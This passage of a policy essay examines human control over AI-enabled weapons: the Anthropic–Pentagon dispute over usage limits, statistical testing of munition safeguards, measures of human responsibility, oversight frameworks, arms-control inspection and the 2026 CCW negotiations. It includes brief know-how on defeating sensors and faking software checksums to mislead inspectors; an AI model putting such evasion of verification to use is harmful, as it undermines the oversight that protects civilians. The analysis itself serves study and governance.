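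The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Lin held that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. They disagree about whether a company may attach conditions when it sells a model, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on them.

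Suppliers can easily defend conditions that describe what a product can safely do. An aircraft manufacturer can set a maximum speed without being accused of taking control of the air force, but if it sold bombers and forbade their use against a particular country, it would be making foreign policy. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons is closer to the speed limit as long as it depends on reliability. The company could strengthen that argument by saying which test results would persuade it to lift the ban. Its ban on mass surveillance depends more on a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, so the democratic objection to it is stronger.

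The "all lawful uses" clause also gives less protection than it seems to. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon writes much of its own policy on them, so the government can widen what the clause permits without asking the supplier. This is a good reason to let the company decide what it will sell, though it doesn't entitle the company to overrule the government.

A fair arrangement would require suppliers to state their restrictions before the sale and keep them fixed for the length of the contract. The customer could then test the model, plan around the restrictions or choose another supplier. No executive at the supplier would have to approve an exception during a battle. The Pentagon could still refuse the terms, but it would not need to punish the company for offering them.

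Even a clause the Pentagon accepted would not affect most AI-assisted targeting. Villar argues that drawing a red line at fully autonomous weapons suggests that human approval is the main safeguard. The strike on the school in Minab came the day after Hegseth's deadline, while planners were using Claude through Maven. It is not publicly known whether Claude handled the school's entry. If people made the final decision, as the American commander says, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have stopped the strike.

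## How built-in limits and social conditions are tested

Amodei objected to putting Claude in autonomous weapons because he thought the model was not yet reliable enough. Tests can support or refute a claim like that if people first agree on what the machine must do and how often it may fail. Testing whether a crew uses its judgement is harder, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching, and testers cannot send the same crew into the same attack hundreds of times.

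### From a specification to a field trial

Testers need a claim that could turn out to be false, and "The munition spares hospitals" is too vague for that. For the radar hunt, a usable specification might be: "While satellite navigation works, fewer than one dive in 1,000 ends within 500 metres of a listed site." This gives the conditions, the required behaviour and the tolerated failure rate. It also shows that the tests will not check whether the list is current. If a hospital has moved and nobody has updated the list, a munition that strikes it still meets the specification.

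Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a weapon meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what people need. A munition that protects an abandoned building, as specified, passes verification but fails validation.

Much of the early testing takes place in simulation. A computer can simulate 100,000 dives overnight with different winds, jamming and radar positions, and include events too dangerous to stage, such as refugees crossing the box. But the simulation contains only what programmers put into it. If they didn't know that a certain weather station looks like a radar to the munition's sensor, the simulation won't reproduce that error.

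Field trials can reveal such gaps. On a test range, crews launch munitions with inert warheads at radars, decoys and stand-ins for civilian objects while another team jams the navigation signal. These trials are slow, and each may use up a munition. Testers can collect more data by flying the sensor over the range under an aircraft, which lets them observe each object many times without a dive. They should also write down what the simulation predicts before each trial. If the predictions are badly wrong, the 100,000 simulated dives are weak evidence of how the weapon will behave.

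Some limits are much easier to test than others. Engineers can run a timer hundreds of times on a bench, in heat, cold and vibration, and it will work the same way over a town as over a desert. A target profile has to work for everything the sensor might detect, so no set of trials can cover every case.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the munition respects the geofence in every one of n trials. If the trials are independent and its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can find the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

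(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a munition is tested 300 times without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, because a munition that failed 1 per cent of the time would get through all 300 trials only about 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

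An army that launched 1,000 of these munitions could still expect almost ten failures if the true rate were just under the 1 per cent bound. To support the specification of one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 dives without a failure, and to support one in 10,000 they would need about 30,000. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then fix the fault and repeat only the failed trial, they can't add the new success to the 299 earlier ones, because they have changed the munition.

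The rule also covers only conditions like those in the trials. If all 300 dives took place over one dry valley in July, they provide little evidence about performance over snow. They may not even count as 300 independent trials, because they share the same terrain and light. If the testers instead make 100 clean dives in each of three settings (desert, farmland and towns), the 1 per cent bound holds for a war with the same mix of settings. For towns alone, the testers have only 100 trials, and the bound is 3 per cent.

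An enemy weakens the inference further, because tests estimate an average failure rate and an enemy looks for the worst case. Suppose the munition always mistakes a lorry with a certain arrangement of poles for a radar, and only one object in 10,000 is such a lorry. There is a 97 per cent chance that 300 random trials will include none of these lorries. But an enemy who discovers the mistake can arrange poles that way on as many lorries as he likes. Armies can look for such weaknesses by using a red team, a group that tries to defeat the weapon as an enemy would. The team can report which tricks worked and how long they took to find, but nobody can calculate the failure rate in a future war from those results.

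### Software changes and legal review

After a software update, the old trials remain good evidence only if engineers can show that the change didn't affect what the trials measured. They usually run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required such tests after changes to a system and called for automating them where feasible.

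Regression tests can miss a new weakness that earlier tests did not cover. This is a particular problem in image recognition, because training a model on pictures of one new radar may change how it classifies ambulances. Engineers can keep more of the earlier test results valid by running the geofence as a separate program on its own processor, so that updating the recognition software does not change the geofence.

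Crews change a weapon's behaviour when they load a new map or target profile, and they can't repeat field trials before every mission. Testers can instead establish the range of settings for which their results hold. Engineers can make the weapon reject settings outside that range, such as a five-hour search when the longest search tested was two hours.

Lawyers rely on these results when they review a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. For the loitering munitions, the last question depends on how often and where the sensor makes false matches. A reviewer might approve them for open country but not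 for towns. Engineers can enforce that restriction with a built-in limit, or the army can issue it as an order.

A legal review covers the weapon's expected use, so a commander can't rely on it to decide whether a particular launch is lawful. The Protocol also leaves difficult questions to each state, such as whether an update makes an existing weapon "new" and whether software that only recommends targets needs a review. Each state reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the results, so outsiders often can't tell whether the lawyers had good test data or only the manufacturer's claims.

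### Testing a crew's judgement

The most direct way to test a crew is to put wrong recommendations into an exercise without telling the crew which ones they are. Suppose the trainers give the crew 200 recommendations and make 20 wrong. They count how many of the 20 the crew catches and how many of the 180 correct ones it rejects. They need both counts because a crew that rejected everything would catch every error.

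The errors should differ in how people could discover them. One might be visible on the screen. Another might require a telephone call to whoever tracks hospitals, so that the exercise tests both whether the crew calls and whether that person answers. To test refusal, the trainers can have the commander order a launch after the sergeant has heard that the hospital moved. They record whether the sergeant objects, how long a lawyer takes to reply and whether the commander waits for the reply.

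The calculation for trials without failures also applies to people, so a crew that catches all 20 errors in a test has shown only that it probably misses fewer than about 14 per cent of similar errors. Crews also tend to perform better in exercises than in real operations. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, people soon become suspicious, but real errors may be so rare that people stop looking for them. Trainers can reduce this problem by hiding a few errors in long, dull exercises. They can't easily recreate a sergeant's fear that his commander will ruin his career, because everyone knows the exercise will end.

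Armies can also monitor real operations, most simply by tracking the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. A low rate may mean that the machine is good or that the crew is passive. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong, a perfect crew would reject two out of 400 on average. But there is about a 13 per cent chance that those 400 contain no errors, in which case the perfect crew would have the same record as a crew that approves everything. A high rate could also have two causes, a bad machine or a crew that distrusts it without good reason. To tell which explanation is right, somebody has to find out later which recommendations were correct, and that is especially hard for targets nobody struck.

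Decision times are similarly hard to interpret. Twenty seconds may be plenty to confirm a tank column that a drone has followed for an hour, but far too little to decide whether a house contains civilians. Testers learn more by checking whether reviewers take longer over difficult cases and whether they open the original pictures and reports. But once reviewers know that their superiors count how often they open these files, some will open them without reading them.

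Interviews can explain things that aren't in the numbers, such as why a reviewer stopped asking questions. But interviewees forget, and they protect themselves and their friends. Records of aborted attacks depend less on memory, particularly if they also include objections that commanders overruled. An auditor could follow the objectors for two years and compare their promotions with those of similar colleagues. A small unit may have too few objectors for a reliable comparison, but even one suspicious transfer is worth asking about.

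Investigations after incidents provide the most detail about how people and machines failed together, as the British report on the Patriot did. But they start with attacks that went visibly wrong, and investigators who know the outcome may think a warning was more obvious than it was. The institution under suspicion also often controls the evidence, as the Pentagon does with its unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike. Armies could learn more by also investigating a random sample of attacks that seemed to go well, since a crew that approved a good target without checking it would otherwise go unnoticed.

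### A measure of the human share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to express the human contribution as a single number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If Z is the action that results and Y is everything the automation contributed, including its sensor readings, analysis and chosen action, then:

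responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the machine's output, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The human scores 0 if the machine's output determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of that output.

Suppose software recommends "strike" half the time and "hold" half the time, and a reviewer follows it in 95 per cent of cases of each kind. The uncertainty about her action is 1 bit, as with a fair coin. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is:

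−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

Her responsibility is therefore about 0.29. If she follows 99 per cent of the recommendations, it falls to about 0.08.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies targets and that a human can always overrule. They assumed that the human is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has some information of her own. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, her responsibility fell below 20 per cent. Because the model leaves out time pressure, the result was the same whether she had to approve each strike or could only stop it. They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that an operator may take the blame for outcomes she hardly influenced.

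The reviewer's share rose when she and the machine's designers valued the outcomes differently. For example, a reviewer who cares much more than the designers did about avoiding civilian deaths should rely less on the machine, even if it is superior. This gives armies a reason to choose reviewers whose priorities differ in some ways from those built into the software.

The measure has a serious weakness, because random disagreement also counts as responsibility. The formula credits the human with everything the machine's output doesn't explain, whatever the reason for it. A reviewer who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 1. With invented numbers, two crews can get the same score while only one is any use. Suppose each receives 1,000 recommendations, evenly split between "strike" and "hold", of which 50 are wrong, and each crew's rejections are also evenly split between the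 two kinds:

| | Careful crew | Random crew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 of 50 | 2 or 3 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 of 950 | 47 or 48 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Responsibility score | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The opposite problem arises when the machine makes no mistakes, because a reviewer who carefully checks every recommendation and always agrees scores 0, the same as one who approves them all without looking.

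The theory excludes the coin-tosser by assuming a rational human, but real people can still behave like her. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had students judge whether rectangles on a screen came from a longer or a shorter group, as if they were checking factory parts for defects. A decision aid suggested an answer with a coloured light. In the first experiment, half of the 60 students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one, and all of them used both a good aid and a poor one.

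In three of the four combinations, the students' average responsibility was fairly close to what the theory predicted for a perfectly rational person. The exception was students with the hard task and the good aid, who scored 46 per cent instead of the predicted 12 per cent because they relied too much on their own poor judgement. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. An army that used the responsibility score as a target could therefore reward its crews for making worse decisions.

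The students also rated their own contribution, and the average ratings closely matched the measured scores across the six groups in the two experiments. But their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. Asking a crew how much influence it had may therefore mainly reveal what it thinks of the software.

A later paper comes closer to dealing with random disagreement. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) add two measures for a single past decision. One compares the probabilities that the person should have reached using all the information with those she would have reached using only the machine's information or only her own. It estimates how much of the combined judgement came from her. The other asks how reasonable her action was:

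reasonableness = e^(U(chosen action) − U(best action))

U is the expected value of an action, given everything she knew at the time. The best action scores 1, and clearly worse ones score close to 0.

In an example from Douer and Meyer, a warning system reports a danger. The probability of danger is 72 per cent based on the report alone, 1 per cent based on the operator's own observation alone, and 8 per cent based on both. She dismisses the warning, but the danger turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer calculate that she should have contributed 79 per cent of the judgement, and that dismissing the warning was entirely reasonable despite the outcome.

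A coin-tosser would lose marks on this measure if she rejected a recommendation despite strong evidence for it. But she would get full marks if her random choice fit the evidence, so investigators would have to look at many of her decisions. They would also have to put numbers on the outcomes, including civilian deaths, and the scale they chose would affect the score. One of the paper's borderline actions scores 78 per cent, but multiplying all the values by ten would drop the score below 10 per cent without changing the decision.

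The original measure also needs a lot of data. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies it to a fault at a dairy, which requires the distribution of the system's signals, the distribution of the worker's actions, and the relation between them. A dairy may produce the same alarms for years, but a targeting crew learns, gets tired and faces an enemy who changes tactics. Douer and Meyer warn that their scores should be used cautiously when conditions keep changing.

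The score also covers only the decision it is applied to. In the radar hunt, the munitions select the targets after launch, so the commander scores near 0 for those selections, though Wood would say the commander was in control all along. The measure can be used to test whether a person approving individual strikes adds anything, but not whether good planning is enough.

### Assessing people and weapons together

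The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik offers something closer to a checklist for commanders. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) draws on official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and identifies five elements, which he arranges in the order of a military targeting process. In the radar hunt, they lead to questions like these:

| Element | Question for the commander | Possible evidence |
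|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Does she know how the munitions fail and what is in the box? | Training records, exercises with hidden errors |
| Weaponeering (matching a weapon and its settings to a target) | Do these munitions and this profile suit the radars? | Field trials, legal review |
| Context control | Do the box and time limit keep the munitions in conditions that testers covered? | Mission settings, recent pictures |
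| Prediction | Can she say what the munitions will probably hit? | Her written forecast, compared with the result |
| Accountability | Can investigators find out who decided what? | Signed orders, logs |

The order matters because each element depends on earlier ones. If the commander doesn't know that the sensor confuses radars with weather stations, she can't choose a suitable box, and her prediction will be wrong. Kwik distinguishes three ways awareness can fail: a person may not understand the weapon, may trust it too much, or may not know enough about the surroundings. These need different remedies, since more training on the munition won't help a commander who doesn't know that the hospital has moved.

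A reviewer of Kwik's manuscript suggested that he might underestimate how hard it is to see how AI systems work. That difficulty would most affect the checklist's prediction row, since a commander can understand everything her instructors know about a munition and still be surprised by it. Comparing her forecasts with the results over many launches would show how often it surprises her. The checklist also has no pass mark, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether her knowledge was enough.

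Ilse Verdiesen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, adds the institutions that supervise the commander. Her Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework is a grid of three layers (the technology, the people working with it, and governance) and three phases (before, during and after a weapon's deployment). An assessor can ask what check exists in each of the nine boxes. An army might, for example, have excellent field trials and crew training but nobody outside the unit who examines its attacks afterwards. Verdiesen argues that other accounts, including Umbrello's, neglect the governance layer.

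To connect the layers, Verdiesen and her colleagues use the Glass Box method, which turns an abstract value into something people can observe. In the radar hunt, "protect the sick" might become "no dive within 500 metres of a hospital whose position someone confirmed in the past six hours". During the attack, monitors check whether the crew and munitions follow this rule. Afterwards, those responsible must explain the attack to a body that can question them. If reviewers find that the hospital moved four hours before the launch, they can shorten the six-hour limit for future attacks.

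This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, and it tests the limit and the crew against the same purpose. But monitors can check only what somebody thought to translate into a requirement. A munition's log can show whether it dived near a hospital, but not whether the sergeant felt free to object. To check that, the army would also have to collect records of objections and of what happened to the people who made them.

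*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) goes further and proposes a single score for how well a state can understand, predict and override a system, intervene in time, and audit its decisions afterwards. The ability to override gets the largest weight, 0.30, but the paper acknowledges that no published study supports a particular set of weights for these five dimensions. Adding up the scores can also hide a fatal weakness. If the weights sum to one, a system that nobody can override could still get 0.70 by scoring perfectly on everything else, although Miller would prohibit it. Setting a minimum for each dimension would be safer.

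### What an inspector from another state could learn

All these tests assume that the assessor has access to the weapon and the crew, which a rival state usually lacks. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with inspecting nuclear missiles. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, and experts from both sides could check such a measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no comparable method, because research into the inner workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

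Some built-in limits have a physical form. An inspector can count warheads, estimate a munition's range from its battery, or check for an antenna that would let a crew call it back. A geofence isn't visible from the outside, but an inspector could read its code and try it with test coordinates. To check the target profile, she would need to run many pictures through the recognition software. Few states would allow this, because her own army could use the results to learn how to fool the software.

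Even with full access, the inspector would know only about the software she examined. She could record its checksum, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the checksum of the software on a munition in the field. But the munition's own computer would have to calculate the second checksum, and an owner who wanted to cheat could program it to return the original one.

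Mission settings are even more sensitive because they reveal what an army wants to attack and where. A state could keep them secret but publish a checksum of its mission log every day. If a strike later killed civilians, the state could release that day's log, and outsiders could use the checksum to confirm that nobody had changed it since. They still couldn't tell whether the original entries were true.

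Training is easier to show to visitors. An inspector can read the course material, question instructors and watch an exercise with hidden errors. But the host chooses which crew she sees and may have told that crew where the errors are. She would learn that the army can run such an exercise, but not how often it does so or whether ordinary crews perform as well.

Command practice is the hardest to inspect. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) looks at what outsiders might learn about it from public information, and warns them to judge the quality of human oversight, not just whether a person is present. Outsiders can sometimes find hints of hurried checking in the number of strikes, official statements and former soldiers' accounts. The paper's main example is the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes those reports, which shows how uncertain such evidence can be.

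While reliable inspection is not yet possible, states can use confidence-building measures, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as reducing risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. For example, a state could publish its procedure for legal reviews, explain how it re-tests updated weapons, or invite foreign officers to an exercise. These steps may reassure a rival that careful procedures exist, but a state that follows those procedures in public can still drop them in wartime. After a disputed strike, a state could also let investigators from a neutral country question the crew, though a sergeant who was afraid to contradict his commander before the launch may be just as afraid to do so in front of foreigners.

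## What governments have agreed to require

States can rarely inspect how a rival commands its attacks, but they can agree on what every army should do. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that states have mostly sought such agreement through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a new protocol.

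Military powers have used that rule to block treaty negotiations. At the December 2021 review conference, most parties wanted to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The parties settled for ten more days of talks.

The talks still produced some agreement. In 2023 the convention's expert group, which is open to all parties, accepted that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets, duration and area, and train its operators (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*). Later that year the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador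 Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations' positions changed.

### A draft with both kinds of measure

In den Bosch's version of 18 December 2025, published by the GGE on LAWS, starts with prohibitions. States may not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. These prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The more original part is a list of measures that should keep the weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They fall into three groups:

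| What the measure acts on | Measures in the December draft |
|---|---|
| The weapon | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements; use only against military objects; no significant change to mission parameters by the system itself; timely deactivation or self-destruction |
| People and organisations | A responsible chain of command; a human assessment of legal obligations; regard for ethical considerations; legal reviews of new and modified weapons; training; investigation of incidents |
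| The link between them | Understandable interfaces; measures against automation bias; realistic tests that show what the weapon can and cannot do |

The first row contains fewer built-in limits than it seems to. States should restrict an attack's duration and area, but they may choose how. In the radar hunt, the commander could load a geofence that excludes the hospital, or she could order her crew to draw the box to avoid it. Only the measures on mission parameters and deactivation clearly require something to be built into the machine.

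Under the deactivation measure, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so either is enough. A munition with a two-hour timer and no radio would therefore satisfy the measure, although Miller would prohibit it because nobody could override it.

The commander's plan meets every measure in the first row, since it specifies one type of military radar, a box, a time limit and a maximum of four strikes. It is unclear whether the plan complies with the prohibition on attacks whose effects she can't anticipate. A two-hour search of empty farmland probably would, but a search of an area that a hospital has just moved into may not, and the draft sets no limit in minutes or kilometres that would settle the question.

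The measures also differ in strength. States "should" limit the weapon, train its users and reduce automation bias. They "must" ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and have effective ways to investigate incidents. Existing law already contains much of what states "must" do, which probably made the stronger verb easier to accept. The main exception was a short paragraph under which states must take all the prohibitions and measures into account in a weapon's "design, development, and use". That paragraph was the closest the draft came to placing a firm duty on the people who build the weapons.

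### The text adopted in September 2026

The group's last session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the document, with the UN's cameras switched off and campaigners out of the room, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Indian news agency IANS. Each of the two delegations had brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number from many other countries. The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

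The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text was not yet public when governments announced the agreement. In den Bosch and several delegations described it at a meeting the following week, for which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* provides an unofficial, machine-generated transcript. They said the adopted text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, prohibits some uses, makes control and human judgement a requirement for complying with the law, and lists measures on risk and accountability.

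The description of the weapons is based on what a system can do. Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch said on the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph, and that the group had considered and rejected wording about a system's purpose or main function, according to a United Nations transcript. A state therefore cannot exempt a munition that can find its own targets by saying that engineers designed it for something else.

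States had argued for years about the word "lethal". According to SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on it, while most wanted to delete it. The December draft kept the word but removed most of its effect, because a weapon counts even if it only damages objects. The description excludes software that merely recommends targets, so the text does not cover most of the AI-assisted targeting in Gaza or Iran.

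Negotiators also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". At the March session, the American delegation had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The new order avoids that term. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Greece also preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

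Italy's delegate added that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". A commander who limits her munitions to a set area and time, then loses contact with them, could plausibly claim indirect control, and Wood would argue much the same. The delegations' accounts include no general duty to be able to recall a weapon.

Under the December draft, states should ensure that the chain of command and the operators understand what a weapon can and can't do. On 3 September, in den Bosch explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so he had changed the text to require only that the weapon "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). His summary after the adoption uses the same words. The weapon used by the commander with only an hour's instruction meets this requirement, even though she doesn't understand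 it. The tracing condition has a similar gap, since it accepts a person who is merely in a position to understand.

### Which half lost more

Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others weakened provisions with wide support. France and the United States themselves named topics on which the group had failed to agree. Put together, the losses look like this:

| What the adopted text lacks | What it would have acted on | Who reports the loss |
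|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | The weapon | Human Rights Watch, IANS |
| References to design and development | The weapon | Human Rights Watch |
| Limits on a system changing its own mission parameters | The weapon | France |
| Technical details of testing | The weapon | France |
| Explainability and traceability | The link between weapon and people | Human Rights Watch |
| Legal review of modified weapons | People and organisations | France, United States |
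| Ethical considerations | People and organisations | Human Rights Watch |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | People and organisations | Washington Post, relayed by IANS |

The text lost more of its built-in limits than of its social conditions. It lost most of the guidance for engineers on how to make a weapon, including the one firm reference to design. The limits on targets, duration and area probably survived, since none of these accounts lists them as missing and the 2023 report already contained them, but armies can meet those limits through orders rather than through the weapon's design. The social conditions lost some specific duties but kept their main principle, that control and human judgement are needed and that people remain accountable.

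Panama's delegate would put more weight on the social losses. He regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. With only a principle and no such guidance, the sergeant in the radar hunt has little to point to when he objects. France also counted the practical side of accountability among the unfinished topics.

The mission-parameter measure seems to have been dropped very late. On the last evening, Türkiye was still stating its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters, which was that a system could navigate and protect itself within parameters a human had authorised. By the next week, France was listing limits on changes to mission parameters among the missing elements. Few built-in limits are less controversial than a ban on a geofenced munition changing its own geofence, so its absence suggests that the problem was wording or time.

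### Words that came and went

Like the adopted text, the December draft had no clause on predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for text on all four to be "restored". By July, in den Bosch had added it, and a delegate at the September session welcomed "the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability", according to a United Nations transcript. The text was taken out again during the last day's bargaining. On these four points, the adopted text is therefore no weaker than the December draft, but much weaker than the draft that states had that summer.

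According to In den Bosch, one reason for the resistance was that some delegations held that terms in this part of the draft were not agreed terms in the law of war and had no shared meaning. He tried to keep them in the draft by explaining what each required in this context. The objection has some force for "explainable", since engineers disagree about what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output. It is weaker for "reliable", because a specification can set a failure rate and testers can check it.

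Dropping the word "predictable" may also matter less than campaigners fear, provided the ban on attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate was kept, because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. The ICRC nonetheless wanted both provisions, because the ban applies to an attack, whereas a predictability requirement applies to the weapon itself. A legal reviewer could have used that requirement to reject a munition years before anyone planned an attack with it.

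A paragraph on making and trading weapons was deleted a day before the others. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. In den Bosch removed the paragraph from his text of 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the diversion of weapons to other users. Without such a paragraph, the text deals with unlawful weapons mainly when someone uses them, rather than earlier, when a manufacturer could still prevent some problems.

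### Did a duty to review AI's targets disappear?

The Post claims that negotiators deleted a requirement for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had seen. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN did not answer its questions.

The December draft does not explicitly contain such a requirement. The nearest measure is a human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". A later version may have turned this into a review of targets. Human Rights Watch does not include the deletion in its own list, though Panama's complaint about missing guidance is consistent with it. The report of the deletion is therefore credible, but it relies on one newspaper's sources.

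It is also unclear what the duty would have covered. If a person had to review each target before the strike, the weapon could no longer attack autonomously, and the requirement would amount to a ban. States that opposed a ban would never have accepted that. A milder duty, to review the class of targets or the intelligence behind it before launch, would have fit the rest of the text. It would also have helped with the outdated map in the radar hunt, so if this was the duty intended, deleting it was a loss.

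### What the Red Cross wants added

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations and asked for two additional restrictions on target profiles. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature".

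The ban on targeting people is based on the difficulty of recognising someone who may not be attacked. A wounded soldier, or one trying to surrender, can look to a sensor much like one who is fighting. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also supports the ban because the weapons might be acquired by armed groups, criminals or police forces, and human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

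The second restriction uses a distinction in the law of war. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, because they are built for military use. Other objects become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to carrying civilians. A munition with a target profile from when the bus carried soldiers would still identify it as a target. An air-defence radar remains a lawful target all week, so the radar hunt would satisfy the restriction as long as the sensor can distinguish radars from weather stations.

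The December draft included a version of this restriction in its measure on military objects, but it was gone by July. So one of the larger cuts to the built-in limits came before the final week began.

The rule would make it harder for armies to fight enemies who move about in ordinary pickup trucks. A pickup with a machine gun bolted to it might count as military by nature, but one carrying ammunition under a tarpaulin would not, so a person would have to choose it as a target. That seems acceptable, since a truck that looks civilian needs to be checked carefully before it is attacked.

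In return, investigators would get a rule they could apply to a captured computer. If the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a profile for propane tanks, as Ukrainian officials indicate, that profile would be unlawful in itself. Without the rule, the drone's makers can argue that the profile is lawful because some petrol stations supply an army.

### How much control, and who decides

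By March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. The United States prefers that people exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the United States argues that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precaution. It also argues that a fixed standard could hamper an army whose enemies follow none, and that commanders, operators and those who approve weapons remain accountable in any case.

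The American position is sound on one practical point. A system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input during the attack than a loitering munition in a crowded town, and a rule strict enough for the munition could leave the base undefended. But states could write that variation into a rule, as Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed, with one level of control for defence against incoming rockets and another for attacks in towns. The phrase "context-appropriate" in the December draft also allows for such differences. The sharper disagreement is over whether anyone outside an army may say that its level of control was too low.

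Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law but said states should decide its "specific forms and methods". He saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on the weapons, which he expected to bring significant humanitarian advantages. Some freedom is reasonable because armies organise their commands differently, but complete freedom would let a state describe any arrangement as control, including one in which a reviewer approves everything on her screen.

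Türkiye joined the consensus, but its delegate stated for the record that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This exception is small, because few serious proposals require such control, and Roff says that meaningful human control never did.

Two other parts of the Turkish statement would matter more if other states adopted them. Türkiye understands that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law, and it reads "must" as binding each state only to the extent of that state's current obligations. Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept that protocol's rules on legal review through this text. Its delegate added that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training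 data, which an inspector would need to check a target profile. Türkiye's understanding doesn't bind other states. The elements aren't binding either, so for now they give states a shared vocabulary but create no new duties.

### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has had its own rules since 2012 in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. They combine design requirements with institutional checks and are in some ways more specific than anything agreed in Geneva.

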